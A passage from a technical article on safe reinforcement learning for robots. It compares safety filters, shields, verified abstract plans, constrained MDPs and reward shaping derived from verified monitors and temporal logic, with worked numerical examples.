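The formula covers one condition and ignores the limits of the motors. With several conditions, a program has to solve a small optimization problem, called a quadratic program, at every step. Krasowski and colleagues describe a way to speed this up that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2019. A neural network first predicts the correction and applies it. The corrected action is often already safe, in which case the program can skip the optimization.

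Model predictive control is another way to project. At each step, a program searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as standing still. If the search fails at the next step, the robot continues with the previous sequence. This backup is important because small numerical errors can leave the search without a solution, as Krasowski and colleagues found.

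Projection changes the policy's behaviour as little as possible, but one disadvantage for learning is that many different proposals lead to the same executed action. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3. About 81% of them exceed the limit, and the robot executes all of these as 0.53 m/s². If the learner records the proposals, the returns don't show whether 0.6 or 1 was better, because the robot did the same thing in both cases. The formula above shows the same problem, since a small change in the proposal along p has no effect on the executed action while the correction is active. With a single motor, this is the only direction. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction restores the difference, since a proposal of 1 is 0.47 from the limit and a proposal of 0.6 is only 0.07 from it. According to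 Krasowski and colleagues, Gros and colleagues argued in 2020 that a policy gradient has to take the projection into account for learning to be stable, whereas Q-learning can record the proposal without any change.

The other disadvantage of projection is that it leaves the robot on the edge of the safe set. After one period at 0.53 m/s², the robot is 27.7 cm from the wall and needs exactly 27.7 cm to stop, so full braking is the only permitted action. In their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the policy with hardly any choice. They suggest projecting to a point some distance inside the permitted range. Fisac and colleagues, whose 2019 work they also discuss, instead replace an unsafe action with the one that leads furthest from danger, and argue that this works better than projection when the real surroundings are uncertain.

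### A first comparison

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods in simulation on balancing an inverted pendulum and on stabilizing a quadrotor drone that moves only in a vertical plane while random disturbances push it. Every filter used the same controlled-invariant set, so no method benefited from a better proof. They trained policies with DQN, PPO for both discrete and continuous actions, and TD3 and SAC, two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions. Each combination ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone.

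No filtered run violated the safety property. Without a filter, the violation rates in the final drone tests were 95% for TD3, 94% for continuous PPO and zero for discrete PPO. The methods differed little on the pendulum. When replacing an action, the filter chose a random permitted one. The learner recorded the action it had proposed.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
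| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |

Averaged over these four algorithms, replacement scored −0.19 and the other two methods each scored −0.25. Replacement also beat projection with SAC, scoring −0.15 against −0.20. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performs best on average, and they advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller.

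The ranking is less certain than the averages make it look. Masking did best with TD3 and projection with continuous PPO. For discrete PPO, replacement leads masking by 0.12, but the standard deviations of the two scores are 0.16 and 0.14. It is also unclear whether a random action or the fallback controller is the better substitute. Switching from the random action to the fallback controller improved continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.27 but worsened discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.34. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often verify a complicated robot through a simple model with an added disturbance. This argument seems to support the safety result better than the ranking, since the policy still has to learn on the complicated robot.

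The results on which action to record are clearer. Discrete PPO with random replacement scored −0.13 when it recorded the proposed action, −0.11 when a penalty was added, and −0.42 when it recorded the executed action. After training, the filter still corrected 82% of the policy's decisions if the learner had recorded the executed action, compared with 2% if it had recorded the proposal. TD3, which is off-policy, did about as well recording the executed action (−0.18) as the proposal (−0.19). On average, the penalty gave the best results for both replacement and projection, although not for every algorithm.

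Recording the executed action helped projection on average but harmed replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement usually changes the action more. For a normal distribution, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the mean is the recorded action minus the mean, divided by the variance. For the policy with a mean of 0.8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², this gradient is −3 if the action is projected to 0.53 m/s² and −31 if it is replaced with full braking. With a return of 5.9 and a step size of 0.01, one recorded projection moves the mean from 0.8 to about 0.6 m/s², while one recorded replacement moves it to −1.0 m/s².

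The filter also corrected actions far more often under projection than under replacement (52% versus 5% of actions with SAC). One likely reason is that a projected action leaves the drone at the edge of the safe set, where the next proposed action is likely to be unsafe too.

### Masks for continuous actions

Masking was at a disadvantage in this comparison. A program cannot list and delete the forbidden actions when actions are continuous, so Krasowski and colleagues rescaled the full range of actions to fit inside the permitted range. They knew of no earlier method for continuous masking. Their version requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. The robot's full range runs from −2 to 1 m/s², with its centre at −0.5 m/s². At 0.38 m, the largest permitted range with this centre runs from −1.53 to 0.53 m/s², which rules out full braking. At 0.30 m, no permitted range has this centre,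 because the robot has to brake at 0.95 m/s² or more.

In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) developed three masks that don't need a common centre. The researchers assume that the permitted actions form a convex set, meaning that every action on a straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted, and that a program can compute the set's centre and boundary. The policy must sample its actions from a probability distribution.

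The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the permitted set through the proposed action and shrinks distances along this line:

a′ = c + (λ_perm / λ_all) · (a − c)

Here λ_perm and λ_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the boundaries of the permitted set and of the set of all actions. At 0.38 m, the centre c is −0.73 m/s². A proposal of 1 becomes 0.53, a proposal of 0 becomes −0.20, and any proposal below −0.73 stays the same, because the two boundaries coincide in that direction. Unlike projection, this mask sends different proposals to different actions, so the learner can still tell them apart. Stolz and colleagues prove that the correct gradient is the one for the original proposal, because the factor by which the mask compresses the probabilities doesn't depend on the network's weights and so disappears from the gradient. A designer can therefore place the ray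 mask outside the policy and leave PPO unchanged.

The generator mask describes the permitted set as a zonotope, which is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a fixed number of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by any number between −1 and 1. The policy outputs these multipliers instead of the action itself. For the wall, the policy outputs one multiplier, u. The acceleration is −0.73 + 1.27u at 0.38 m and −0.5 + 1.5u at 1 m, where every acceleration is permitted. The method requires the same number of generators in every state, and its gradient formula assumes a normally distributed policy.

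The distributional mask is the direct counterpart of masking for discrete actions. It sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Exact gradients need the derivative of the total probability of the permitted set. Stolz and colleagues could not compute this derivative for zonotopes, so they treated the total as a constant. This is the same error as using π instead of π_m in the discrete case. They suggest that this approximation may explain why the mask learned slightly less well.

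They tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks, training ten policies for each method. In the first, Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. The next two involve stabilizing a drone, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In the last, a two-legged walker must keep the combined output of its six joints below a power limit, which is a restriction but not a safety property. The replacement method used a random permitted action. The table gives the average return of the finished policies, where higher is better.

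| Method | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

In these results, masking clearly beat random replacement on Seeker and the walker, and the two methods were about equal on the two drones. Replacement may therefore have led in the first benchmark partly because the mask there was crude. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking is the better choice when the permitted set isn't too small. The permitted set covered 70% of all actions on Seeker and about a quarter on the drones. But the suggestion doesn't fit the walker, where the set covered only about 8% and masking had its largest lead. If an untrained policy drew its proposals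 evenly from all actions there, random actions would replace more than nine in ten of them, so the policy's choices would have little influence on what happened. Replacement by a good fallback controller might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

Plain PPO scored so badly on the walker because each violation of the power limit ended the episode. When Stolz and colleagues stopped enforcing the limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask but broke the limit almost all the time. Compared with plain PPO, computation on the walker took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask, 2.5 times as long with replacement and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

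Convexity is probably the hardest assumption to meet on a mobile robot. If a robot drives towards a pillar, it may be able to pass on the left or right but not go straight ahead, so the permitted steering angles fall into two separate ranges. None of the three masks covers this case, but replacement does because it only has to check one angle at a time.

### Shields and verified abstract policies

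Putting a filter around a learner became known as shielding through 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues. They computed the shield from a rule in linear temporal logic, as in the game described earlier, and placed it before or after the policy's choice. Krasowski and colleagues describe a variant between masking and replacement, in which the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. At 0.38 m, a robot that ranks accelerating first, coasting second and braking third would coast. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random. In this design, the learner records the executed action, and Alshiekh and colleagues also proposed recording the rejected one with a penalty.

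A shield of this kind checks every individual action, which requires a model at the same level of detail. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues instead verify a coarse plan before training and remove every action that contradicts it (*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, 2017). In their first test problem, a robot collects flags in a building where security cameras watch some of the doorways, and detection ends the mission. The robot should reach the exit with a probability of at least 75% and collect more than two flags on average. The abstract model treats each room or hallway as a single place and each action as a move to a neighbouring one, which reduces the number of states from 14,976 to 448.

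Even this small model allows about 4 × 10⁹⁹ plans. Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 at random and checked them with the probabilistic model checker PRISM. Of these, 14 met both requirements. They kept the ones that no other plan beat on both safety and flags, and chose three for training. If a plan excludes room A, for example, the robot cannot select the step into it. The robot still has to learn where the flags are and how to cross the doorways it may use.

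With the most ambitious of the three plans, the trained robot reached the exit in 78% of runs and earned an average reward of 4.5, mostly from flags. With the most cautious plan, it reached the exit in 90% of runs and earned 2.85. Both results match PRISM's calculations. Without a plan, the robot reached the exit in only 72% of runs, below the requirement, and earned 4.01. Learning with a plan took 100,000 episodes, whereas the robot without one still did worse after 20 million.

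The second test problem is a simulated system that helps a person with dementia to wash their hands. It decides when to give a spoken prompt, learns which style of voice works best and calls a caregiver after too many mistakes. Mason and colleagues required the probability of a call to lie between 5% and 20%, so that the caregiver would see the person regularly without being overburdened. Maximizing reward does not by itself keep a learner within this range, and the unrestricted learner called the caregiver in only 0.04% of cases and caused a distress score of 8.31. With the three selected plans, the caregiver was called in 8%, 13% and 18% of cases, and distress fell to between 1.38 and 2.17.

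Here, however, the restriction slowed learning. Training took 100 million episodes instead of one million, because the plans forbade prompts in many situations and the system had fewer chances to try voices. Restricting actions can speed up learning by removing useless trials, as in the building, but these plans removed trials that the system needed in order to learn.

Mason and colleagues' guarantee is also weaker than that of a filter that checks every action. Their abstract model assumes that the robot crosses each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it, but the robot has to learn to do this. At the door to room A, the chance of detection is 6% at the edge of the camera's view and 18% in the middle. The room has only one door, so the robot must cross it twice per visit. A robot that has learned to keep to the edge gets in and out undetected 88% of the time, but one that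 walks through the middle does so only 67% of the time, which is below the required 75%. Mason and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the robot learning an optimal policy, so it does not cover training. In the hand-washing problem, the plan with the most frequent calls ended at 18% instead of the calculated 17%, which they attribute to incomplete learning.

### Limiting the average cost instead

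Designers who have no model can use a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to the reward and limits its expected total:

maximize E[G] subject to E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …] ≤ d

C₁, C₂ and so on are the successive costs, and d is the limit. If hitting the wall has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0 and the costs aren't discounted, the expected cost is the probability of a collision. A limit of 0.01 allows a collision in one run out of a hundred.

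A common algorithm subtracts λ times the cost from the return, raising λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Because the algorithm adjusts the penalty, the designer can set an acceptable accident rate instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a crash. Krasowski and colleagues think the main advantage is that the learner needs no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, and they consider such methods promising where unsafe actions do little damage.

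But while λ is still too small, the robot can coast at 0.30 m, whereas a filter prevents this from the first episode. The limit also applies only to the average over many runs of the finished policy. Even a limit of zero isn't a hard restriction, because the algorithm can only estimate the cost from trials. A policy that crashes in 1% of its runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs in a row without a collision.

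## How can a verified model shape the reward?

A filter keeps the robot from accelerating when it is 0.38 m from the wall, but it signals to the learner only that the action was forbidden, not by how much. The controller monitor compares the 0.38 m of free floor with the 0.4075 m that the robot would need, and the shortfall of 2.75 cm can go into the reward. Qian and Mitsch developed a general way to turn a monitor into such a number, the safety margin of an action.

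### From a monitor to a safety margin

A monitor consists of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". Qian and Mitsch replace each of these with arithmetic:

- A comparison such as d ≥ 0.4075 becomes the difference d − 0.4075.
- "And" becomes the minimum of the two values, because both conditions have to hold.
- "Or" becomes the maximum, because one condition is enough.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
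- An equality such as a = 1 becomes minus the size of the deviation, so it is zero when the equality holds and negative otherwise.

Equalities need a further rule because their value is never positive, so the minimum in "a = 0 and d ≥ 0.35" could never be positive either. Coasting would score zero both at 0.38 m, where the robot has 3 cm to spare, and at 1 m, where it has 65 cm. Qian and Mitsch therefore leave the equality out when it holds and use the value of the remaining condition. If the equality fails, they use only the deviation.

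For the robot at 0.38 m and 1 m/s, the monitor's three alternatives give these values:

| Action | a = −2 | a = 0 and d ≥ 0.35 | a = 1 and d ≥ 0.4075 | Margin (largest value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | −3 | −1 | −0.0275 | −0.0275 |
| Coast | −2 | 0.03 | −1 | 0.03 |
| Brake | 0 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Qian and Mitsch prove that an action passes the monitor if its margin is positive and fails if its margin is negative. An action with a margin of zero also passes if the monitor uses only "≥" and "=", as this one does. If a monitor mixes "≥" with ">", an action with a margin of zero may pass or fail.

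The margin is useful for learning because it is predictive. Many researchers measure safety with signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities should behave over time and also assigns a number to each run. The property "the distance is always at least zero" would give the robot a positive value, 0.275 m, after it accelerated, even though it could no longer stop in time. Mitsch points out that users of such a logic have to write the predictive condition by hand, whereas the proof of a verified model provides it. He says a negative margin means that the action will inevitably lead to an unsafe state unless a fallback controller steps in. That is true for the wall, where the formula is exact. But for the robot on an open floor, the formula can require up to √2 times the distance actually needed, so some actions with a negative margin are harmless.

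A positive margin is harder to interpret because it measures by how much an action satisfies its own condition, not how safe the robot is afterwards. Braking is always safe in the model, but it scores 0 while coasting scores 0.03. At 1 m, coasting scores 0.65 and accelerating scores 0.59, while braking still scores 0. A reward for large margins would therefore discourage this robot from braking.

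The minimum also compares quantities with different units. Suppose a monitor also requires the acceleration to stay below the motor's limit of 1 m/s². A robot that accelerates at 0.9 m/s² when it is 1 m from the wall has 0.6 m to spare, but it is only 0.1 m/s² below the limit. Its margin is therefore 0.1, which hardly depends on the distance to the wall.

### Penalizing violations

Qian and Mitsch combine the margin with the ordinary reward for progress, which they call goal-oriented. The learner receives only the goal reward if its action passes the monitor, and the goal reward plus the negative margin if the action fails. They ignore positive margins because a robot rewarded for staying far inside the safe range might become too cautious to make progress.

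For the wall, this adds −0.0275 to the reward for accelerating at 0.38 m. Even if the robot brakes fully afterwards, it hits the wall during its fifth decision, which contributes −100 × 0.9⁴, or −65.6, to the return. The penalty is immediate, but it changes that contribution by only 0.04%. A learner would still need to crash to learn anything, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

The designer therefore has to rescale the margin. Any function works if it keeps positive values positive, negative values negative and zero at zero. Qian and Mitsch offer a "strong penalty" that leaves positive margins unchanged and cubes negative ones. Cubing enlarges a number only if its magnitude exceeds 1, so the effect depends on the units. In metres, the margin of −0.0275 becomes about −0.00002, which makes the penalty over a thousand times weaker than it was before cubing. In centimetres, the same margin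 is −2.75 and becomes −20.8. A designer who copies the function from one project to another could make the penalty negligible without noticing.

Another of their functions, designed for speed limits, never weakens a violation, because it takes the cube root of violations smaller than 1 and cubes larger ones. In metres, the robot's −0.0275 becomes −0.30. The result still depends on the units, but any distortion makes the penalty larger, which is the safer error. A designer can also apply a function to only some of the variables. For example, a vehicle that brakes harder than its model assumes technically violates the model, but Qian and Mitsch see no reason to penalize this as heavily as speeding.

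A third function rewards driving close to a limit by replacing a positive margin m with 1/m. When the robot coasts at 0.38 m, its margin is 0.03 m and it gets a reward of 33, more than three times what it gets for reaching the plate. This function can therefore easily change which policy is best, even though it never changes the sign of a margin.

When every goal reward is zero or negative, Qian and Mitsch recommend subtracting a fixed amount at each violation. This amount should be at least as large in magnitude as the worst goal reward the robot can receive in one decision, so that even the smallest violation noticeably lowers the reward. The offset probably matters more than the shape of the scaling function, because most violations that matter for learning are small.

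### A vehicle approaching speed limits

Qian and Mitsch tested their rewards in the driving simulation from *LongiControl*, by Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues. The vehicle controls only its acceleration, deciding every 0.1 s how hard to accelerate or brake, up to 3 m/s². The speed limit on the test route is 50 km/h for the first 250 m, 80 km/h up to 500 m, 40 km/h up to 750 m and 50 km/h after that.

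The original reward has four penalties, for deviating from the current limit, using energy, jerking and speeding. The penalty for speeding is necessary because the penalty for deviating treats 5 km/h too fast and 5 km/h too slow alike. When Dohmen and colleagues trained with the deviation penalty alone, the vehicle broke the limits. Qian and Mitsch replaced the penalty for speeding with margins from a verified model of a train protection system. The model requires a train to start braking when its distance to the next sign falls to

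(v² − w²)/2B + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + vε)

where w is the speed allowed beyond the sign. This is the stopping-distance formula for the wall, except that the train has to slow down to w instead of zero. A vehicle travelling at 80 km/h has to start braking about 66 m before the 40 km/h sign.

The monitor was connected to the simulator in two ways. In the usual setting, the vehicle must be slow enough when it reaches the next sign. In a deliberately odd setting, it has to meet each limit only by the end of the zone. This setting was meant to show that the formal model influences what the vehicle learns.

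| Reward | Epochs until training converged | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | Drove closest to the limits |
| Violation penalty, usual setting | 1,250 | Some vehicles complied, others were too fast when a lower limit was coming |
| Violation penalty, odd setting | 1,750 | No violation of the monitor |
| Scaled penalty, odd setting | 3,000 | Violated the monitor on entering the 40 km/h zone |
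| Potential-based, odd setting | 2,250 | No violation of the monitor |

The drop from 3,000 epochs to 1,250 doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Qian and Mitsch trained the baseline with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the other policies with 0.00001. The policies also converged to different behaviour. The baseline scored best on the original reward, and the others left a larger gap to the speed limit. Their faster convergence to more cautious behaviour may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that they learned the original task faster.

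The safety results are mixed. Qian and Mitsch conclude that their rewards generally keep the level of safety of a hand-tuned reward, which is a modest claim for a reward derived from a proof. They suggest that a stronger scaled penalty could help the vehicles that drove too fast before a lower limit. But the scaled penalty they tested, which also encouraged driving close to the limit, was the one that led to a violation in the odd setting. They recommend adding a shield for reliable safety.

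A vehicle can also exceed the speed limit without violating the monitor. One of the monitor's alternatives lets a vehicle that is already above the current limit keep its speed, as long as it doesn't accelerate and still has room to slow down for the next target. In the odd setting, the formula would let a vehicle enter the 40 km/h zone at 80 km/h and hold that speed for about 184 m. The underlying proof is about the speed at a particular point on the track, so a reward made from it can't penalize anything else.

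### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Penalties can have side effects, as the reward for small margins showed. One way to avoid them is potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action and s′ the state after it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever function the designer chooses. They also proved that no other kind of added reward has this property in every MDP.

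The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, write out the sum for an episode of N decisions. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign and the same discount. What remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state is the same for every policy, so Φ(s₀) makes no difference. The potential of the final state can differ, so designers set it to zero.

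For the robot at the wall, let Φ be the distance travelled in metres. The first coasting decision takes the robot from 0 to 0.1 m and earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The learner now receives a reward for approaching the plate long before the robot reaches it. In the run that coasts for seven decisions and brakes for five, the robot has travelled 0.94 m before the last decision, so the last shaping reward is −0.94. This cancels the earlier shaping rewards in the return, which is 3.1, as it was without shaping.

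It is easy to forget to set the final potential to zero, and the reward can then favour a crash over a safe stop. Suppose the designer makes the potential 1,000 per metre travelled and keeps it at the end. A robot that stops 5 cm from the wall gets a return of about 271. One that brakes one decision too late and hits the wall gets 279, because it has travelled further and arrived sooner.

When the conditions hold, potential-based shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is optimal, so it can't make an unsafe task safe. In the earlier example, the riskier policy reaches the plate one decision sooner. If it crashes in 0.5% of its runs, its expected return is about 3.3, compared with 3.1 for the safer policy. Any potential adds the same constant to both returns, so the riskier policy stays ahead by the same amount. A penalty for violations can put the safer policy ahead because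 it can change which policy is optimal.

### Does the guarantee cover the safety margin?

Qian and Mitsch also use the margin as a potential. The potential of a state is the margin of the decision that led to it, and the added reward is the current decision's margin minus the previous decision's. They set γ to 1 in this formula and cite the 1999 theorem for the guarantee, but the theorem doesn't directly cover this version, for two reasons.

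The potential depends on the previous action, whereas the theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state. This difference does not change which action is best, because the previous action is already fixed when the robot chooses the next one, so the previous action's margin adds the same amount to every option. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same argument for potentials that depend on the history of visited states, and concludes that the best action in each state stays the same.

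If the potential instead depends on the action the robot is about to choose, the learned Q-value of each action is too low by exactly that action's potential, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. At 0.38 m, coasting and braking can both earn 5.9. With margins in centimetres as the potentials, coasting would appear to be worth 5.9 − 3 = 2.9 and braking 5.9, so the robot would brake even though coasting is just as good. Adding each action's potential back before comparing the actions corrects the error. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a published method for converting arbitrary advice into potentials was thought to preserve the optimal policy but turned out to alter it.

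The discount factor is the real problem. The cancellation requires the potential and the learner to use the same γ. Dohmen and colleagues list 0.99 for the learner, and Qian and Mitsch report using their settings apart from the learning rate. With 1 in the potential and γ in the learner, the added rewards sum to

γᴺ⁻¹Φ_N − Φ₀ + (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᴺ⁻²Φ_(N−1))

The last term doesn't cancel. At γ = 0.99, the learner keeps 1% of the margin at each step, which favors policies with large margins and can change which policy is optimal.

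The effect is probably small in this experiment. Suppose the margin is the gap to a speed limit of 50 km/h, measured in m/s. Driving 1 m/s slower adds 0.01 to the reward per decision, but the penalty for deviating from the limit subtracts 0.072. The final potential, which isn't set to zero, hardly matters early in the drive, because discounting over 700 decisions reduces it to less than a thousandth of its value. It could influence the last few seconds. Setting γ to 0.99 in both places and the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee.

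However, the restored guarantee would apply to a reward without a speeding penalty, because Qian and Mitsch had removed that penalty. The best policy would be whichever one was best with no safety term. So the theorem can't explain why the vehicle with the potential-based reward complied with the monitor. It more likely complied because of the other penalties, the leftover margins or incomplete training.

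Using a monitor as a potential does have one advantage: the formula stays the same throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee is for fixed potentials, while many current methods adjust theirs as the learner improves. He also warns that common parts of training programs, such as reward normalization, make it less clear when the guarantee holds.

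### Rewards from temporal logic

A safety margin judges one decision at a time, but some tasks are about the order of events. Manganaris and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building that has to keep visiting two offices forever. In linear temporal logic, the task is

□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂

O₁ means that the robot is in office 1, and O₂ that it is in office 2. The square means "always" and the diamond "eventually", so the robot must keep returning to both offices forever.

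A designer might give the robot 1 point whenever it enters an office. In the survey's example, the robot reaches office 1 after 6 moves and then needs 10 moves to get from one office to the other. With γ = 0.9, patrolling both offices earns a return of 0.91. But if the robot can leave office 1 and re-enter it in two moves, doing that repeatedly earns 3.1, so the best policy never visits office 2.

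The usual solution is an automaton like the one in the shielding games, and the patrol needs only two automaton states. The automaton starts in the state "office 1 next", moves to "office 2 next" when the robot enters office 1, and moves back when the robot enters office 2. The designer marks the transition back as accepting. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton makes this transition infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition.

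The policy must depend on the automaton's state as well as the robot's position. Halfway between the offices, the position alone doesn't determine which way to go, and a policy that always turns the same way there never completes a round. As in the games, the position and the automaton's state are combined into one state, and the resulting model is called a product MDP. With 100 positions and two automaton states, it has 200 states. The automaton's state serves as a small memory, so the reward again depends only on the present state, the action and the next state.

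The learner now receives 1 point for each accepting transition and nothing for going in and out of office 1. The first point arrives after 16 moves and the next after 36, so the patrol earns 0.23. To make the reward less sparse, the designer can turn the automaton into a reward machine, in which every transition has its own reward. If reaching office 1 also earns a point when that visit is due, the first reward arrives after 6 moves. The robot can't collect this point twice in a row, because the automaton has changed state. A designer worried about side effects can instead give each automaton state a potential. The invariance theorem applies because the automaton state is part of the product MDP's state.

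The reward can also give partial credit within a single step. The specification language SPECTRL, from *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), rewards the robot according to how close it is to triggering the automaton's next transition. This combines the automaton with the kind of number that Qian and Mitsch compute from a monitor.

If the robot can't finish the task, partial credit can give the highest return to a policy that makes less progress than another would. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives examples of this and proposes checking the success rate every so many episodes, then adjusting how much the remaining steps count. The paper covers tasks that a robot can complete in finite time, unlike the endless patrol.

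Some formulas are harder to translate than the patrol. Manganaris and colleagues write that the first work of this kind, by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used automata with a more complicated acceptance rule, called a Rabin condition. Hahn and colleagues later showed that for some tasks no reward based on this rule makes the right policy optimal. Simple Büchi automata like the one above avoid this problem but can't express every task. For example, they can't express "eventually stay on the charging plate forever", because the automaton would have to detect when the final stay has begun. Researchers now use automata that may guess such a moment in a restricted way, and the guess can become an extra action for the policy to learn.

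Automaton rewards don't require a verified model of the robot. The automaton represents the task formula exactly, but nobody has proved that the robot can carry out the task or that the policy will. Qian and Mitsch's margins, in addition to describing the task, contain proven knowledge about motion.

### Endless tasks and finite experience

Even with the right automaton, discounting can make the wrong policy optimal. Suppose the robot must also stay out of the conference room while people are using it. A short route through the room takes 20 moves per round, but in 5% of rounds someone comes in while the robot is there. The task then fails permanently, and the robot receives no further reward. A long route around the room takes 40 moves per round and is always safe.

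The robot is certain to fail eventually on the short route, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. On the long route, the probability is 1. But with γ = 0.9 and 1 point per completed round, the short route has an expected return of 0.145 and the long one only 0.017. The long route has the higher return only if γ²⁰ exceeds 0.95, so γ must be above 0.9974. Even the 0.99 from the driving experiment would be too low. If people came in during only 1% of rounds, γ would have to exceed 0.9995.

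This also happens outside temporal logic. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) gives an example with two choices, where one is better when γ is above 1/3 and the other when it is below. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a threshold for γ, different for each problem, below which the discounted optimum can be worse in the long run. Setting γ very close to 1 doesn't fully solve this because learning algorithms typically work poorly there, as *Reward Tweaking* notes. Qian and Mitsch mention work by Jiang and colleagues that turned temporal formulas into potentials and sped up learning, but its tests covered only algorithms that maximize the average reward instead of a discounted sum.

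A robot that learns only from trials also cannot rule out very small risks. If the risk of meeting someone on the short route were one in 10,000 per round, the robot would still have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 rounds without meeting anyone. Yet an endless patrol on that route is certain to fail with this risk and certain to succeed with none. For any number of trials fixed in advance, there is some risk so small that the robot would probably miss it, but that would still make the patrol fail. So no learner is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for every such environment after a fixed number of trials.

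A deadline removes the difficulty. If the task is to complete ten rounds, a risk of one in 10,000 per round lowers the chance of success by only about 0.1%, so a learner that misses it loses very little. A verified model can also help by ruling out some events or giving a lower limit for the probability of others. The robot can't learn these facts from its own successful rounds.

The robotics results are still some way from endless patrols in real buildings. In their 2026 survey, Manganaris and colleagues report that in 2024 Bagatella and colleagues extended reward-machine shaping to tasks with infinite runs and succeeded on several manipulation and locomotion tasks. In 2025, Hsu and colleagues used temporal formulas to shape rewards in tasks with several robots, and Jackermeier and Abate trained a single policy that takes a sequence of subgoals as input, so it can handle new formulas without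 retraining. Manganaris and colleagues note that navigation has often been the most complex test for policies of this general kind. Most of the methods assume that the robot always knows which statements, such as "I am in office 1", are true, but some researchers use probabilities instead.

### What a reward can enforce

A margin penalty can correct one weakness of the crash penalty. The riskier policy at the wall loses 100 points only in the 0.5% of runs in which the floor is slippery. If the verified model includes the possibility of a slippery floor, a monitor can flag the risky decision in every run, whether or not the robot slips. If the policy makes this decision at its eighth step, a penalty of 1 lowers its return by 0.9⁷, or 0.48, to about 2.8, which is below the safer policy's 3.1. Any penalty above about 0.33 would be enough to reverse the ranking. The designer no longer has to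 guess the probability of a crash and only has to make the penalty larger than anything the robot could gain by the violation.

But this only determines which policy is best. The learner still has to find that policy, and it learns about a penalty by receiving it. With the simple learning rule and step size used earlier, a penalty of 1 lowers the probability of a forbidden action from 50% to about 49.9%. The softmax function never assigns a probability of zero, so a policy that samples its actions can make a forbidden action rare but not impossible. Always choosing the most likely action avoids sampling an unlikely forbidden one, but in states rarely reached in training, the most likely action may be forbidden.

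A reward can also train a safe robot to do its task, which a filter cannot, and Mitsch suggests that proofs could help here too. A liveness proof shows that a system can reach its goal, often using a quantity that measures progress. For the robot that creeps to the plate at 0.2 m/s, this quantity could be the remaining distance, which shrinks by 2 cm per decision. The learner would earn a reward for getting more than 2 cm closer per decision, which is more than the proof requires. Mitsch lists this as an open challenge. In the rewards that he and Qian tested, only the safety part comes from a proof.

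## Does verifying the model before training make the trained policy safe?

Suppose a designer has verified a model, used it to train a policy, and watched the robot stop in front of the wall a thousand times. It is tempting to conclude that the policy is safe. The proof supports this conclusion only if four premises hold:

- The safety property describes the harm that people want to prevent.
- The model covers everything the robot meets, including the state in which it starts.
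- The robot executes only permitted actions, both during training and afterwards.
- The sensors and the monitor work, and the monitor delivers its result in time.

Given these premises, the robot cannot hit the wall, because it starts in a state from which it can stop and every permitted action leads to another such state. None of the premises depends on the policy, so a network with random weights is as safe as a trained one if something limits its actions to the permitted ones. A proof about the model doesn't establish whether the trained policy would be safe without that limit.

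### How the premises can fail

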